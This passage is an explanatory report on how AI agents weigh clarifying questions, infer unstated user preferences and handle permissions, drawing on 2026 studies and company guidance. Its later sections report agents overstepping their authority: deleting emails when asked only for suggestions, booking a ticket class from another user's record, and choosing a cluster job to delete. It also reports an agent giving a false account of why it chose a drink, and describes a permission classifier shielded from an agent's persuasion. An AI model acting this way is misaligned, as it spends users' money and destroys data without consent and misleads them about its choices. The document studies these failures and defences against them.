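| Midday | 75 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Evening | 40 | 100 | 60 | 58 |

An agent using minimax regret would book the midday flight, because that choice can be at most 25 points worse than the one it would have made knowing the user's preference. An agent that trusted the 0.7 estimate would book the morning flight. Which is better depends on how much the designer trusts that estimate and how much worse a very bad result is than a mediocre one.

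An agent can also use maximum regret to guide its questions. An answer rules out some utility functions, so maximum regret can only fall or stay the same, and the agent can keep asking until the regret is acceptably low. In the table, a reliable answer to "Morning or evening?" reduces maximum regret from 25 to zero.

Choosing the question is harder. Wang and Boutilier first consider picking the one that guarantees the largest reduction in regret whatever the user says. This can stall because every available question may have a reply that doesn't reduce regret. In their tests, the best strategy was to weight each reply by its probability and choose the question with the largest expected reduction. This reintroduces some probabilities, but only for choosing questions, not for the final decision.

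Because the method considers the worst case, an unlikely possibility counts as much as a likely one. If the agent cannot rule out that the user has a midday appointment they can't miss, the midday flight may have the largest maximum regret.

### Estimates from language models

Chajewska's and Boutilier's methods start with a fixed list of outcomes and a fixed form of question. People ask language-model agents for almost anything, in their own words, so the agents need another way to estimate what a question is worth.

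One approach measures how much the user's answer to a question reduces the agent's uncertainty, without assigning values to outcomes. *CLAIM* (2026) groups a model's possible responses to a request by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the groups. It then recalculates the entropy with the user's clarification included. The fall in entropy is the information gain, and the system picks the question with the largest gain.

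Information gain doesn't account for the stakes. If the probability that the user prefers the morning is 0.7 and the probability that they prefer the evening is 0.3, the entropy is about 0.88 bits, and a reliable answer removes all of it. The information gain is the same whether a mismatch is worth 40 points or 90, but the question is worth 18 points in the first case and 3 in the second.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. After the agent uses a tool, this "clarifier" decides whether to ask the user something. During training it receives a reward equal to

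(1/L) × [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

where "goal" is a written statement of what the user really wants and L is its length in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. A question earns a positive reward if the exchange makes the true goal more probable to the model. Staying silent earns zero, so a distracting question can do worse than no question. A second model plays the user and reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions. With a more helpful simulated user, the clarifier could earn rewards by asking something vague.

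Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on simulated retail and airline customer service. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the clarifier, which asked 1.2 questions and added 0.3 steps per task. When a larger model without the special training took the clarifier's place, it asked more than twice as many questions, and success was slightly lower than with no clarifier. As the researchers allowed more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

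The improvement is modest partly because missing information caused few of the failures. One of the agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when instructions were vague and on 18% when it received the user's full intentions at the start. The clarifier raised its success rate on vague instructions to 17.8%, almost as high as with full intentions.

*CLEAT*, published in October 2026, comes closer to the original value of information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but could not help the agent choose. Asking about a deadline for arrival could. They define the value of a question as

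g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far and z is what the agent might ask about. Q is the average result if the agent asks about z and then carries on, and V is the average result if it simply carries on, with any cost of the interaction included in both. During training, the researchers run the same agent several times each way from the same point in a simulated conversation, with the same hidden goal, and compare the scores. A second component, the controller, learns to predict the difference. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

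The textbook formula assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of an answer, whereas g measures what a particular agent does with it. If the user says "evening" and the agent confuses the two booking codes, the question can have a negative value. The value also changes as training improves the agent. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller partway through, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

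With a small open model, *CLEAT* had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On travel tasks it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Other gains were small. On airline service it scored 35% against 33.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also tried guiding the training with information gain instead of g. Information gain did worse than g in all six settings where they compared the two, and worse than no guidance in two of them. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

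Coding agents can also improve without calculating the value of asking a question. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested agents on software problems that lacked important details in *Ask or Assume?*. Their system separates detecting missing information from writing code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

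*CONTRA* (2026) reports that such a system still relies on the model's own judgment about whether to ask, and often misses necessary questions. It instead generates a wide range of questions and then filters them. With at most five questions allowed, it beat *Ask or Assume?* for all four coding agents tested, on a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. An agent can't calculate the value of a question it never thought of, so generating a wide range of questions may matter as much as filtering them.

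### When the answer arrives

An answer is worth less after the agent has acted. Before the agent books a flight, the answer to "Morning or evening?" is worth 18 points. Suppose the agent has already booked the morning flight, and switching to the evening flight would leave a user who prefers the evening with 55 points instead of 100. The answer is then worth 0.3 × (55 − 40) = 4.5 points.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t. It is at most the answer's value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. To measure the decline in value, they took 84 tasks with missing information from an existing collection and supplied the information after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the full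 task normally required. The agents could not ask for it themselves. The experiment covered three benchmarks, four models and more than 6,000 runs.

The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that require tools. The figures show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
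| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with a missing goal does not know what to produce, and if it pursues the wrong goal, most of its work is wasted. If the agent is missing an input, it does not know which data to use, but it can sometimes find out by exploring.

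Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that agents do worse with information that arrives after the midpoint than with none. The results in the input column fit that claim, but those from the code-repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro do not. Agents on those tasks succeeded 71% of the time when they received the goal after 90% of the actions, compared with 46% when they never received it. On the third benchmark, a simulated office, the timing of the goal made no clear difference. The samples are also small, and the goal column above is based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

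The researchers also ran 300 sessions of the office tasks in which agents could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

It is sometimes better to wait before asking, because the agent may find the answer itself or discover that the question no longer matters. If the evening flight has sold out, asking "Morning or evening?" has no value. For the travel errand, a sensible agent would check availability, ask, and then book.

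### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula gives poor results if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its users want the morning flight, but only 70% of them do. It will calculate that the question is worth 3 points when it is worth 18. If the agent subtracts 5 points for an interruption, it will guess, and its users will be an average of 13 points per booking worse off than if it had asked. The mistake will not show up in the calculation, so a designer has to compare the agent's probabilities with what users turn out to want. *CLEAT* and Deng's clarifier were both tested with simulated users, so their results do not establish how well the methods would work with real people.

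An agent may also leave out the possibility that matters most. A user who writes "Move my Friday flight to Saturday" might mean the Saturday of the following week. If the agent has considered only this Saturday's flights, it has in effect given the later date a probability of zero, and no reply to "Morning or evening?" can raise it. If the user meant the later date and answers "evening", the agent books a flight for the wrong week. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it considers only the utility functions in its set, and *CLEAT* can choose only from a prepared list of things to ask about. An agent can reduce the risk by including the date in its question, which gives the user a chance to notice the error.

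The burden of interrupting someone is often the least certain number in the calculation. Boutilier includes the mental effort and time needed to answer, but treats the burden of each question as fixed to keep the model simple. It actually varies with what the user is doing and how many questions they have answered that day. Waiting for an answer can also hurt the user, since the last evening seat may sell while the message sits unread. A rough estimate is enough in the flight example, because any burden between 3 and 18 points would lead the agent to ask when a change is expensive and guess when it is cheap. When the question's value is close to the burden, the result depends on a number that the designer has probably chosen without evidence.

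The formula measures only how good the booking is. If a user prefers to choose for themselves, the designer has to add that separately, as a smaller penalty for asking or even a benefit. The agent can learn this preference by asking the user once how often they want to be consulted. The answer may help little with a single booking, but the agent can use it on every later trip.

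## When an agent may fill in a preference nobody stated

If "Morning or evening?" is not worth an interruption, the agent has to choose a flight itself. It also has to fill in many smaller preferences, since "Move my Friday flight to Saturday" doesn't specify the seat, the meal or the checked bag, and few users would want a question about each. Suppose again that the user has approved charges up to $100, so that only the preference is missing.

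### Where a guess can come from

The user's own record is usually the best source for a preference they haven't stated. Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested its value in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), using 771 simulated delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 users. Four models completed 5.5% to 8.7% of the tasks on average without long-term memory, and 17.5% to 26.9% when they could search the user's recorded preferences.

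A record shows what someone chose from the options they had, which may not be what they like. Ten evening bookings may only mean that the user's Friday meeting used to end at five. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, OpenAI's current guidance is that a model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. The model should also consider whether stored information is out of date or easy to misread.

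An agent's own guesses can distort the record too. If the user chose an evening flight once and the agent guessed "evening" the next nine times, the user chose the time for only one of the ten bookings. The other nine show at most that the user didn't complain. OpenAI wants its models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and an agent can do that only if it stores the two separately.

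Other people's choices can help an agent that knows little about the user, as in the program that used earlier patients' answers to decide what to ask a new one. They are less reliable as a substitute for the user's own answer. In one comparison setup, Hu and colleagues let agents retrieve other users' preferences. They labelled each preference with its source, told the agents to treat other users' preferences as weak hints, and reserved at least seven of ten places for the current user's own preferences when there were enough to fill them. For the service tasks, they also barred the agents from copying another user's exact preferences into a final action.

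Some agents wrongly applied one user's preferences to another. One user asked for round-trip flights to Seoul on particular dates. The test required economy, but the agent booked and paid for a business-class ticket because a different user preferred business class. Another agent ordered a hot milk tea for someone whose record specified extra ice, and wrongly attributed the choice to that person's own past preference. An audit confirmed such misuse in 235 (about 3.5%) of the 6,809 failed service tasks in which agents had seen other users' preferences. A language model screened the tasks and confirmed the misuse, so the audit may have missed cases.

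The system that Hu and colleagues recommend shares only procedures between users, including which preferences a type of task usually involves, and never retrieves other users' preferences. An agent can learn from other users that drink orders require a temperature, and then look up the temperature this user likes. Sharing procedures raised average success on the service tasks by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points over an otherwise similar system without sharing. The gain is small, but sharing procedures and not preferences is sensible, because people who order the same drink face the same choices even when they choose differently.

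An agent can also follow a convention of the trade. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted for sales of goods, allows courts to use trade customs to interpret and supplement a contract. It gives priority to the contract's express terms, then to the parties' past dealings with each other, then to trade custom. An agent could similarly give priority to the user's instructions, then to their past choices, then to the convention.

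Conventions are reliable when the user knows them and expects others to follow them. An accountant who asks for a balance sheet probably wants the standard layout. But 03/04 means March 4 to an American and April 3 to a Briton. Some users also have rules that no convention would predict. In a coding test that Hu and colleagues used, one simulated user required every function name to end in "_y".

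The last source is the model's own habits. A model may choose the first option in a list, or the one that appeared most often in its training data. These habits sometimes match what people usually want, since models learn from text that people wrote. But they are not evidence of what this user wants, and the model may not treat the resulting choice as a guess.

### Whether models notice that they are guessing

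*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone's stated preferences do not settle a choice. Suppose a tourist ranks four outings, from best to worst: museum, beach, market, castle. The ranking shows that they would rather visit the museum and the market than the beach and the castle, because the museum ranks above the beach and the market ranks above the castle. It does not show whether they would rather visit the museum and the castle than the beach and the market. That depends on how strongly they prefer the museum to the beach and the market to the castle.

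The researchers generated preference lists, most with 50 to 200 items, and wrote matching questions, some of which the lists settled and some of which they did not. They gave each type of question 30 times to four models, all since superseded. When a list did not settle a question, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model recognised this. When comparing two bundles, the models were almost always right if the list settled the comparison, but they did much worse if it did not, as the table shows.

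| Model | Recognised that the list did not settle it | Chose a bundle and stated the assumption | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 3% | 80% |

The four models silently chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item in 70% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. All four still did this when the choice was between one highly ranked item and a larger bundle, sometimes of more than 20 items. For the tourist, that would mean preferring one trip to the museum over a month of other outings.

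The models also filled in missing preferences. When asked to rank four items, only two of which were on a person's list, Claude, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS always ranked more than those two, even when the question included the words "if known". On other questions, Gemini sometimes added the missing items to a list in alphabetical order. An agent that did this would choose Air France over United for a user who had never mentioned either.

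Letting the models answer "not enough information to decide" had mixed results. In one test, Hosseini and colleagues had the models work out whether a set of pairwise comparisons linked two items. With the added option, all four models recognised unlinked pairs almost every time, but Claude's accuracy on pairs linked by a long chain of comparisons fell from 100% to 33%. An agent with the same tendency would ask users about preferences they had already settled. Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably fix the problem either. When they could write code, they got every unsettled bundle comparison wrong because they built the assumption into the program.

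This scoring is stricter than most users would be. Choosing the weekend that includes the tourist's favourite outing is a reasonable guess that a friend might also make. The models also had to answer in a single turn, which ruled out clarifying questions. But counting stated assumptions as correct raised the scores by at most 17 percentage points. An agent that asks or discloses only when its model detects a missing preference will do neither in cases like these.

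### Asking, guessing silently and stating the guess

A designer could have the agent ask about every missing preference it notices. This makes most sense when users' preferences differ widely, mistakes are serious and the user is available to answer. Someone planning a honeymoon may enjoy the questions and would hate to find the hotel already chosen. Always asking also avoids relying on the agent's estimate of how likely it is to guess right, which may be badly wrong.

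The rule fails when the user isn't there. Suppose a user gives an agent 200 receipts at night, asks for an expense report by eight in the morning and goes to bed. At the third receipt, the agent stops to ask whether to file a cab ride under "Taxi" or "Ground transport". The user would have accepted either label, but in the morning finds the question instead of a report.

The agent can also fill in a preference without telling the user, when its guess is probably right and the choice is easy to undo. If a user has chosen an aisle seat on every flight for three years, even a message saying the agent picked one is a small nuisance. Most competent assistants work this way, and people value them partly because they don't report every decision.

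A mistake is easy to undo only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a travelling user asks an agent to schedule a client call for three o'clock, and the agent assumes the user's home time zone. Correcting the calendar entry would take five seconds, but the time zone is hidden in it, and the user discovers the mistake only when the client writes to ask where they are. So a designer should also consider whether the user is likely to see the result before it matters. A plane seat is safer to guess in this respect, because the seat number appears on the boarding pass.

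The agent can also act on its guess and tell the user what it assumed. It might write, "I booked the evening flight because you've chosen evenings before. You can switch for free until midnight." The user doesn't have to wait for the agent and has to reply only if the guess is wrong. If the agent is right seven times in ten, only three users in ten need to correct it.

Disclosing an assumption does little good after an irreversible action. Telling the user "I assumed you no longer needed the 2019 photos" doesn't help once the agent has deleted them. Disclosure also fails when the list of assumptions is too long. If an agent attaches forty of them to a report, the user may stop reading before reaching the one that doubles the budget. The stated reason can also be false. The agent that ordered the hot milk tea attributed another person's habit to the user, and a user who read "as you usually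 have it" might have believed it. An agent should therefore link a stated assumption to the record entry that supports it, so the user can check.

An agent can combine these policies in one errand. For the Saturday flight, it could choose the aisle seat silently and say it assumes the user still wants to check a bag. If changing flights later would be expensive, it could ask whether the user prefers a morning or evening flight.

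### What contract law does about gaps

Courts face a similar problem when two parties leave something out of a contract and later disagree about it. A default rule is the term a court fills in unless the parties agreed otherwise. Many economists who studied contracts thought courts should choose the term most parties would have wanted, so that most people would not need to write it down. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner challenged this view in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They pointed out that parties may leave a gap because spelling out the term is more trouble than it is worth, or because one of them knows something important and gains by keeping quiet about it.

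A default contract term that most parties would want may let a party that is keeping quiet stay quiet. Ayres and Gertner proposed that courts sometimes use a "penalty default" instead, a term that at least one party would not want, so that party has a reason to speak up and negotiate a different one.

One of their examples comes from sales of goods. If a contract leaves out the price, US courts will fill in a reasonable one. If it leaves out the quantity, they generally refuse to enforce the contract, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. The parties rarely intend zero, but they can easily write down a quantity, while a court would struggle to work out what they had in mind.

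Another example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. Ayres and Gertner argue that this rule gives a miller with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

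If 70% of users prefer morning flights, an agent that follows the majority will book the morning flight, and the other 30% will get the wrong one unless they speak up. The agent can do better by basing the default on the user's own record, though that takes more information and creates more room for error. Following the majority also ignores how much each user has at stake. An agent ordering lunch for a stranger shouldn't choose peanut noodles just because most people have no nut allergy.

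An agent that uses a penalty default chooses a safe but unsatisfying result. Suppose a user writes "Clear out my old files" without defining "old". The agent could list the files by age and delete nothing, much as a court treats a missing quantity in a contract as zero. Almost no user wants only a list, but it prompts them to take a few seconds to name a date that the agent could not have guessed safely.

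A penalty default prompts people to share information only if they know about it. A miller who has never heard of the rule in *Hadley* has no reason to mention his profits. A user who comes back from a week's holiday to a full disk has suffered the penalty without a chance to avoid it. Unlike a court, an agent can often ask before anything goes wrong, so the penalty default is most useful as a fallback for when nobody answers.

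Users often leave a preference unstated because they haven't thought about it, and seldom because withholding it from their own agent would give them an advantage. The company that runs the agent, however, has seen thousands of similar bookings and knows which gaps cause trouble. Ayres and Gertner discuss a comparable case, in which a house buyer backs out and forfeits a deposit, and the seller and the real estate broker have not agreed on how to divide it. A rule giving the seller all of it would encourage the broker, who knows such things happen, to raise the subject in advance. Similarly, requiring a company to refund any fee that results from its agent's undisclosed guess would give the company a reason to make the agent disclose its guesses.

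The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes default rules. OpenAI (2025) explained that a model could in theory work out many details from general principles, but that doing so each time would be impractical and make its behaviour less predictable. Only an explicit instruction can override some of these defaults. Context or the user's history can override others, which OpenAI calls guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version keeps this distinction. A travel-booking agent could also use it, letting a user's past bookings change the default seat but requiring an explicit instruction to change the destination.

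### When there is no preference to predict

A user may have no preference about the missing detail until someone asks. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that how the question is asked affects what they prefer.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with gambles in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One gamble in a typical pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two were worth almost the same. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern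 among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing pay more attention to the chance of winning. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed this and related work and concluded that people often construct preferences when they need them instead of recalling them.

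People's choices also depend on what other options they are offered. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky had people choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When a second group could also choose a camera at about $470, 57% took the $240 camera and only 22% took the cheapest. If people had been reporting a fixed ranking, adding a third camera could not have made the middle one more popular.

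The way an agent writes a question can influence the answer. Suppose a user is choosing between a plain ticket and one with extra legroom for $40 more. If the agent adds a $300 business-class ticket to the list, the ticket with extra legroom may start to look like a sensible compromise. Marking one option as recommended could also influence the user's choice.

This is a problem for the idea that a missing preference is what the user would want if asked. If two fair ways of asking produce different answers, there may be no single answer to predict. The agent could know how the user would respond to each version of the question and still not know which flight to book. More data about the user would not help, because the user has not formed the preference yet.

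Not all preferences are constructed this way. A strict vegetarian will refuse the steak however the agent arranges the menu, and people who fly every week usually know which seat they like. People are more likely to construct a preference when the choice is unfamiliar or when they have to trade off two things they value, such as money and time.

If the user has no preference because they don't care, as with the font on an invoice, the agent can choose anything reasonable without telling them. Asking would only make them invent an opinion. The case for asking is stronger if the user is torn, for example between a morning and an evening flight. Answering "Evening, please" is then more like making a decision than reporting an existing preference, and the decision belongs to the user even if different wording would have led to a different one. The agent can at least avoid steering it by leaving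 out options nobody is likely to want and showing prices in the same form. It can also ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on which flights are listed, such as "Do you have to be anywhere on Saturday?"

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models to ask about everything. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 29, 2026 has a new subsection called "Consider context carefully". As Cornelißen summarises it, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action would be expensive. Preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. If a user asks how the model used what it knows about them, it should answer fully and accurately.

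According to Mowshowitz, the revised Spec also covers ambiguous requests: the model should try to satisfy every plausible reading if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. When a request could refer to either of two flights, a chatbot can often describe both, but an agent can't buy both tickets. The model should also check with users who might regret their request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the document's five values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms.

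Cornelißen mentions one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. Most people would agree that it should ask, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. But the user clearly wants to pay the real supplier, so the agent is missing a fact, and perhaps permission to pay the new account, rather than a preference. A bill 15% higher than usual would be a harder test. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

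The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to users' unstated goals and standards. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as finding a way to put a question to someone or making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before a destructive action, when stopping to ask is most likely to be worth the delay.

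For the Saturday flight, the two companies' guidance would probably lead to similar behaviour. An agent following either could choose the seat itself, and would have good reason to ask about the time if switching later were expensive. The guidance differs more in form. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character. A rule telling the agent to state its assumption, or to ask first if the action is expensive, is easier for an outsider to test, while a general request for good interpretation may work better in situations no rule covers. Both depend on the model noticing that it has made an assumption. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

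## How permission is granted, updated and inferred

An agent can often choose a seat or a departure time for a user who has mentioned neither. To spend $60 of the user's money, it needs permission specific enough to show whether it covers that payment. A user who writes "You can pay for changes" has given permission without saying which bookings the agent may change, how much it may spend on them, or when the permission ends.

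### What a grant has to settle

Many agents identify an action by the tool that performs it. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) show why this is too coarse in *Options, Not Clicks*. In their example, an agent needs pricing data to answer a product inquiry, and a user tired of prompts clicks "Always Allow" for the file search tool. The agent later uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory. The permission covers that search too, because it applies to the tool rather than to specific files.

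The ConLeash system records four things about each tool call the user approves: where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what effects the call has, such as reading or deleting. A later call goes ahead if it stays within an approved boundary on all four. Otherwise, the user gets a new request. The user decides how wide the boundary is, for example one file or the folder that contains it. In a test on 984 sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that exceeded the user's permission.

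A grant also has to cover the consequences of an action, which may not be obvious from its description. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be permitted on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user has said that a contractor must not see the client list. The agent is allowed to copy the list into a project folder and to give the contractor access to that folder, but doing both breaks the rule. A user who approves each step separately could miss this, so the paper proposes showing the user what the next action would do when combined with the earlier ones.

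Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. "Charges up to $100 are fine" might mean $100 for each flight change or $100 in total. If the agent has already paid $60 for one change and the airline then moves the flight, the agent may pay another $60 only under the first reading.

A grant of permission can easily omit how long it lasts. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, lets a user approve an exact payment once or ask for a rule that allows further payments to the same vendor. A language model drafts the rule from the user's words, and the rule takes effect only after the user confirms it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that consent to a single action traditionally ends when the action is done, whereas consent to a long task can continue indefinitely if nobody defines its scope. Withdrawing consent partway through may not stop the task, because a second agent working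 on it may continue.

Many designs have no clear way to withdraw permission. Of the 21 systems surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions. The commercial agents in the survey generally did better. But when the researchers tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. Reopened sessions also kept their earlier permissions.

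### The Authorization Closure Graph

Users often change part of a request after approving it. Suppose a user approves flights for passengers A and B, each under a $100 cap, and then moves B to Saturday. If the agent discards every approval, it has to ask about A again. If it keeps every approval, it might buy B a flight the user never accepted. The Authorization Closure Graph, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, cancels only the approvals that depend on what has changed.

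The graph links three types of records, called nodes. An authority node holds something the user has granted, such as the $100 cap. An evidence node holds a fact from a trusted source, such as the airline's current fare. A derived node holds something that follows from other nodes, such as the amount the agent is about to pay. The graph links that amount to the fare and the cap because it depends on both.

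Each node has a version number, which goes up when its value changes. A derived node is marked available if its value is up to date and, separately, authorized if the user's grants cover that value. Evidence nodes never count as authorized, because looking up a fare does not give permission to pay it.

Developers assign each derived node one of three rules:

| Rule | When the value is authorized | Example |
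|---|---|---|
| Inherit | The grants it depends on are in force | The date on the ticket, copied from the date the user approved |
| Bounded | Those grants are in force and the value is within a stated limit | An $80 fare under a $100 cap |
| Confirm | The user has approved the current version of this value | The loss of the unused part of a travel certificate |

For a bounded node v, the rule is

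auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × Πᵤ auth(u)

Here avail(v) is 1 if the value is up to date, b(v) is 1 if it is within the limit, and u ranges over the grants that v depends on. Each factor is otherwise 0, so a single 0 removes the authorization. The inherit rule leaves out b(v). The confirm rule replaces everything after avail(v) with q(v), which is 1 only if the user has approved the current version.

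With an $80 fare and a $100 cap, every factor is 1 and the agent may pay. If the fare rises to $120, the system marks the old payment as unavailable and calculates a new one. The new payment is available, but it exceeds the cap, so b(v) is 0 and the agent may not make it. The system then shows the user the new fare and the $20 excess, and asks whether to raise the cap for passenger B's booking. Passenger A's cap stays at $100.

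The confirm rule covers the earlier example of a $500 certificate spent on a $348 fare. If the user approves only the fare and the payment, q(v) stays at 0 for the $152 loss, so the system holds the booking until the user approves the loss too. If the fare changes, the approval of the loss lapses. Even if the fare then returns to $348, the user has to approve the $152 loss again, because the first approval applied to an earlier version.

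Before any action that changes something, the system authorizes the action, blocks it or asks for what is missing. It blocks actions that break a business rule the user cannot waive. When it asks, it leaves out anything that would follow automatically from another answer. For example, if a total follows automatically from a missing date, the system asks only for the date. Wang and colleagues prove that this method produces the smallest request that covers everything missing. It may not produce the shortest conversation, since an answer can reveal a new consequence that needs approval.

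Sometimes the system needs information from the user as well as permission. In one example, a user wants to cancel a flight and the airline requires a reason, so the system offers five choices, including health and weather. Someone who answers "health" has given a reason but has not authorized the cancellation, a principle Wang and colleagues sum up as "missing context is not permission". If the airline's rules then forbid the cancellation, the system blocks it. Otherwise, the system shows the exact action with any charge or refund and waits for the user to reply "CONFIRM". It accepts no other reply as permission, not even "yes, go ahead".

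Each confirmation can be used only once. In one test, a user wanted to pay $396 to upgrade the cabin, then switch from a connecting flight to a nonstop one and receive a $510 refund. The user had asked to confirm the steps separately. After the upgrade, the system updated its information about the ticket and asked for a new confirmation before the flight change, even though that step returned money. An agent without the system never completed the flight change.

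Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from a customer service benchmark. They counted an action as unsafe if it broke policy or lacked adequate authorization. Agents took at least one unsafe action in 75 of 492 runs without the system and in 8 with it. Three other safeguards each reduced the total only to between 41 and 45. In five of the six combinations of model and domain, agents completed at least as many tasks with the system as without it.

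The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the airline tasks with all three models.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe action, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 49 |
| Checks each action separately, without structured requests for what is missing | 19 |
| Also requests what is missing, but forgets grants between actions | 14 |
| Cancels all grants after a relevant change | 21 |
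| Requests every missing item, including redundant ones | 16 |
| Needs no separate approval for consequences | 18 |
| Keeps separate grants for actions approved as a group | 18 |
| Full system | 6 |

Each task ran only once per model, so small differences between the partial versions may be due to chance. But even the best of them had more than twice as many unsafe runs as the full system.

Another test used 936 constructed cases. In most of them, permissions or facts changed just before a recorded action. Reusing the old approval without checking for changes led to an unsafe action in 702 cases. Discarding all earlier approvals was safe but required too many answers from the user. When the user could answer at most four requests, that method reached the right outcome in 25% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the graph.

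The system depends on rules that developers write by hand for each tool. If nobody has written down that the unused part of a certificate disappears, the system won't ask about the $152. A language model played the users in the airline and retail tests, so those results cannot show whether real people would read each disclosure before typing "CONFIRM".

### Reading permission in what the user wrote

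The graph requires explicit confirmation, but many agents act on their own reading of an instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authority. In one example, a user asks only for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, but the agent archives and deletes some itself. The user loses nothing important. Across 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they did so about as often when the action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

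Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may have kept them within their limits, or they may have asked more often when they were already being careful.

A developer can have a second model check whether the user has authorized an action. Claude Code's auto mode does this without prompting the user each time. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan since version 2.1.283. Many users will therefore have their permission inferred by a model unless they change the setting.

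According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. Most other actions go to a second model, the classifier, unless the user's settings already allow them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it that the user had already approved something.

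The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In an example from Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized a cancellation, but the agent had chosen the job, which might have belonged to someone else.

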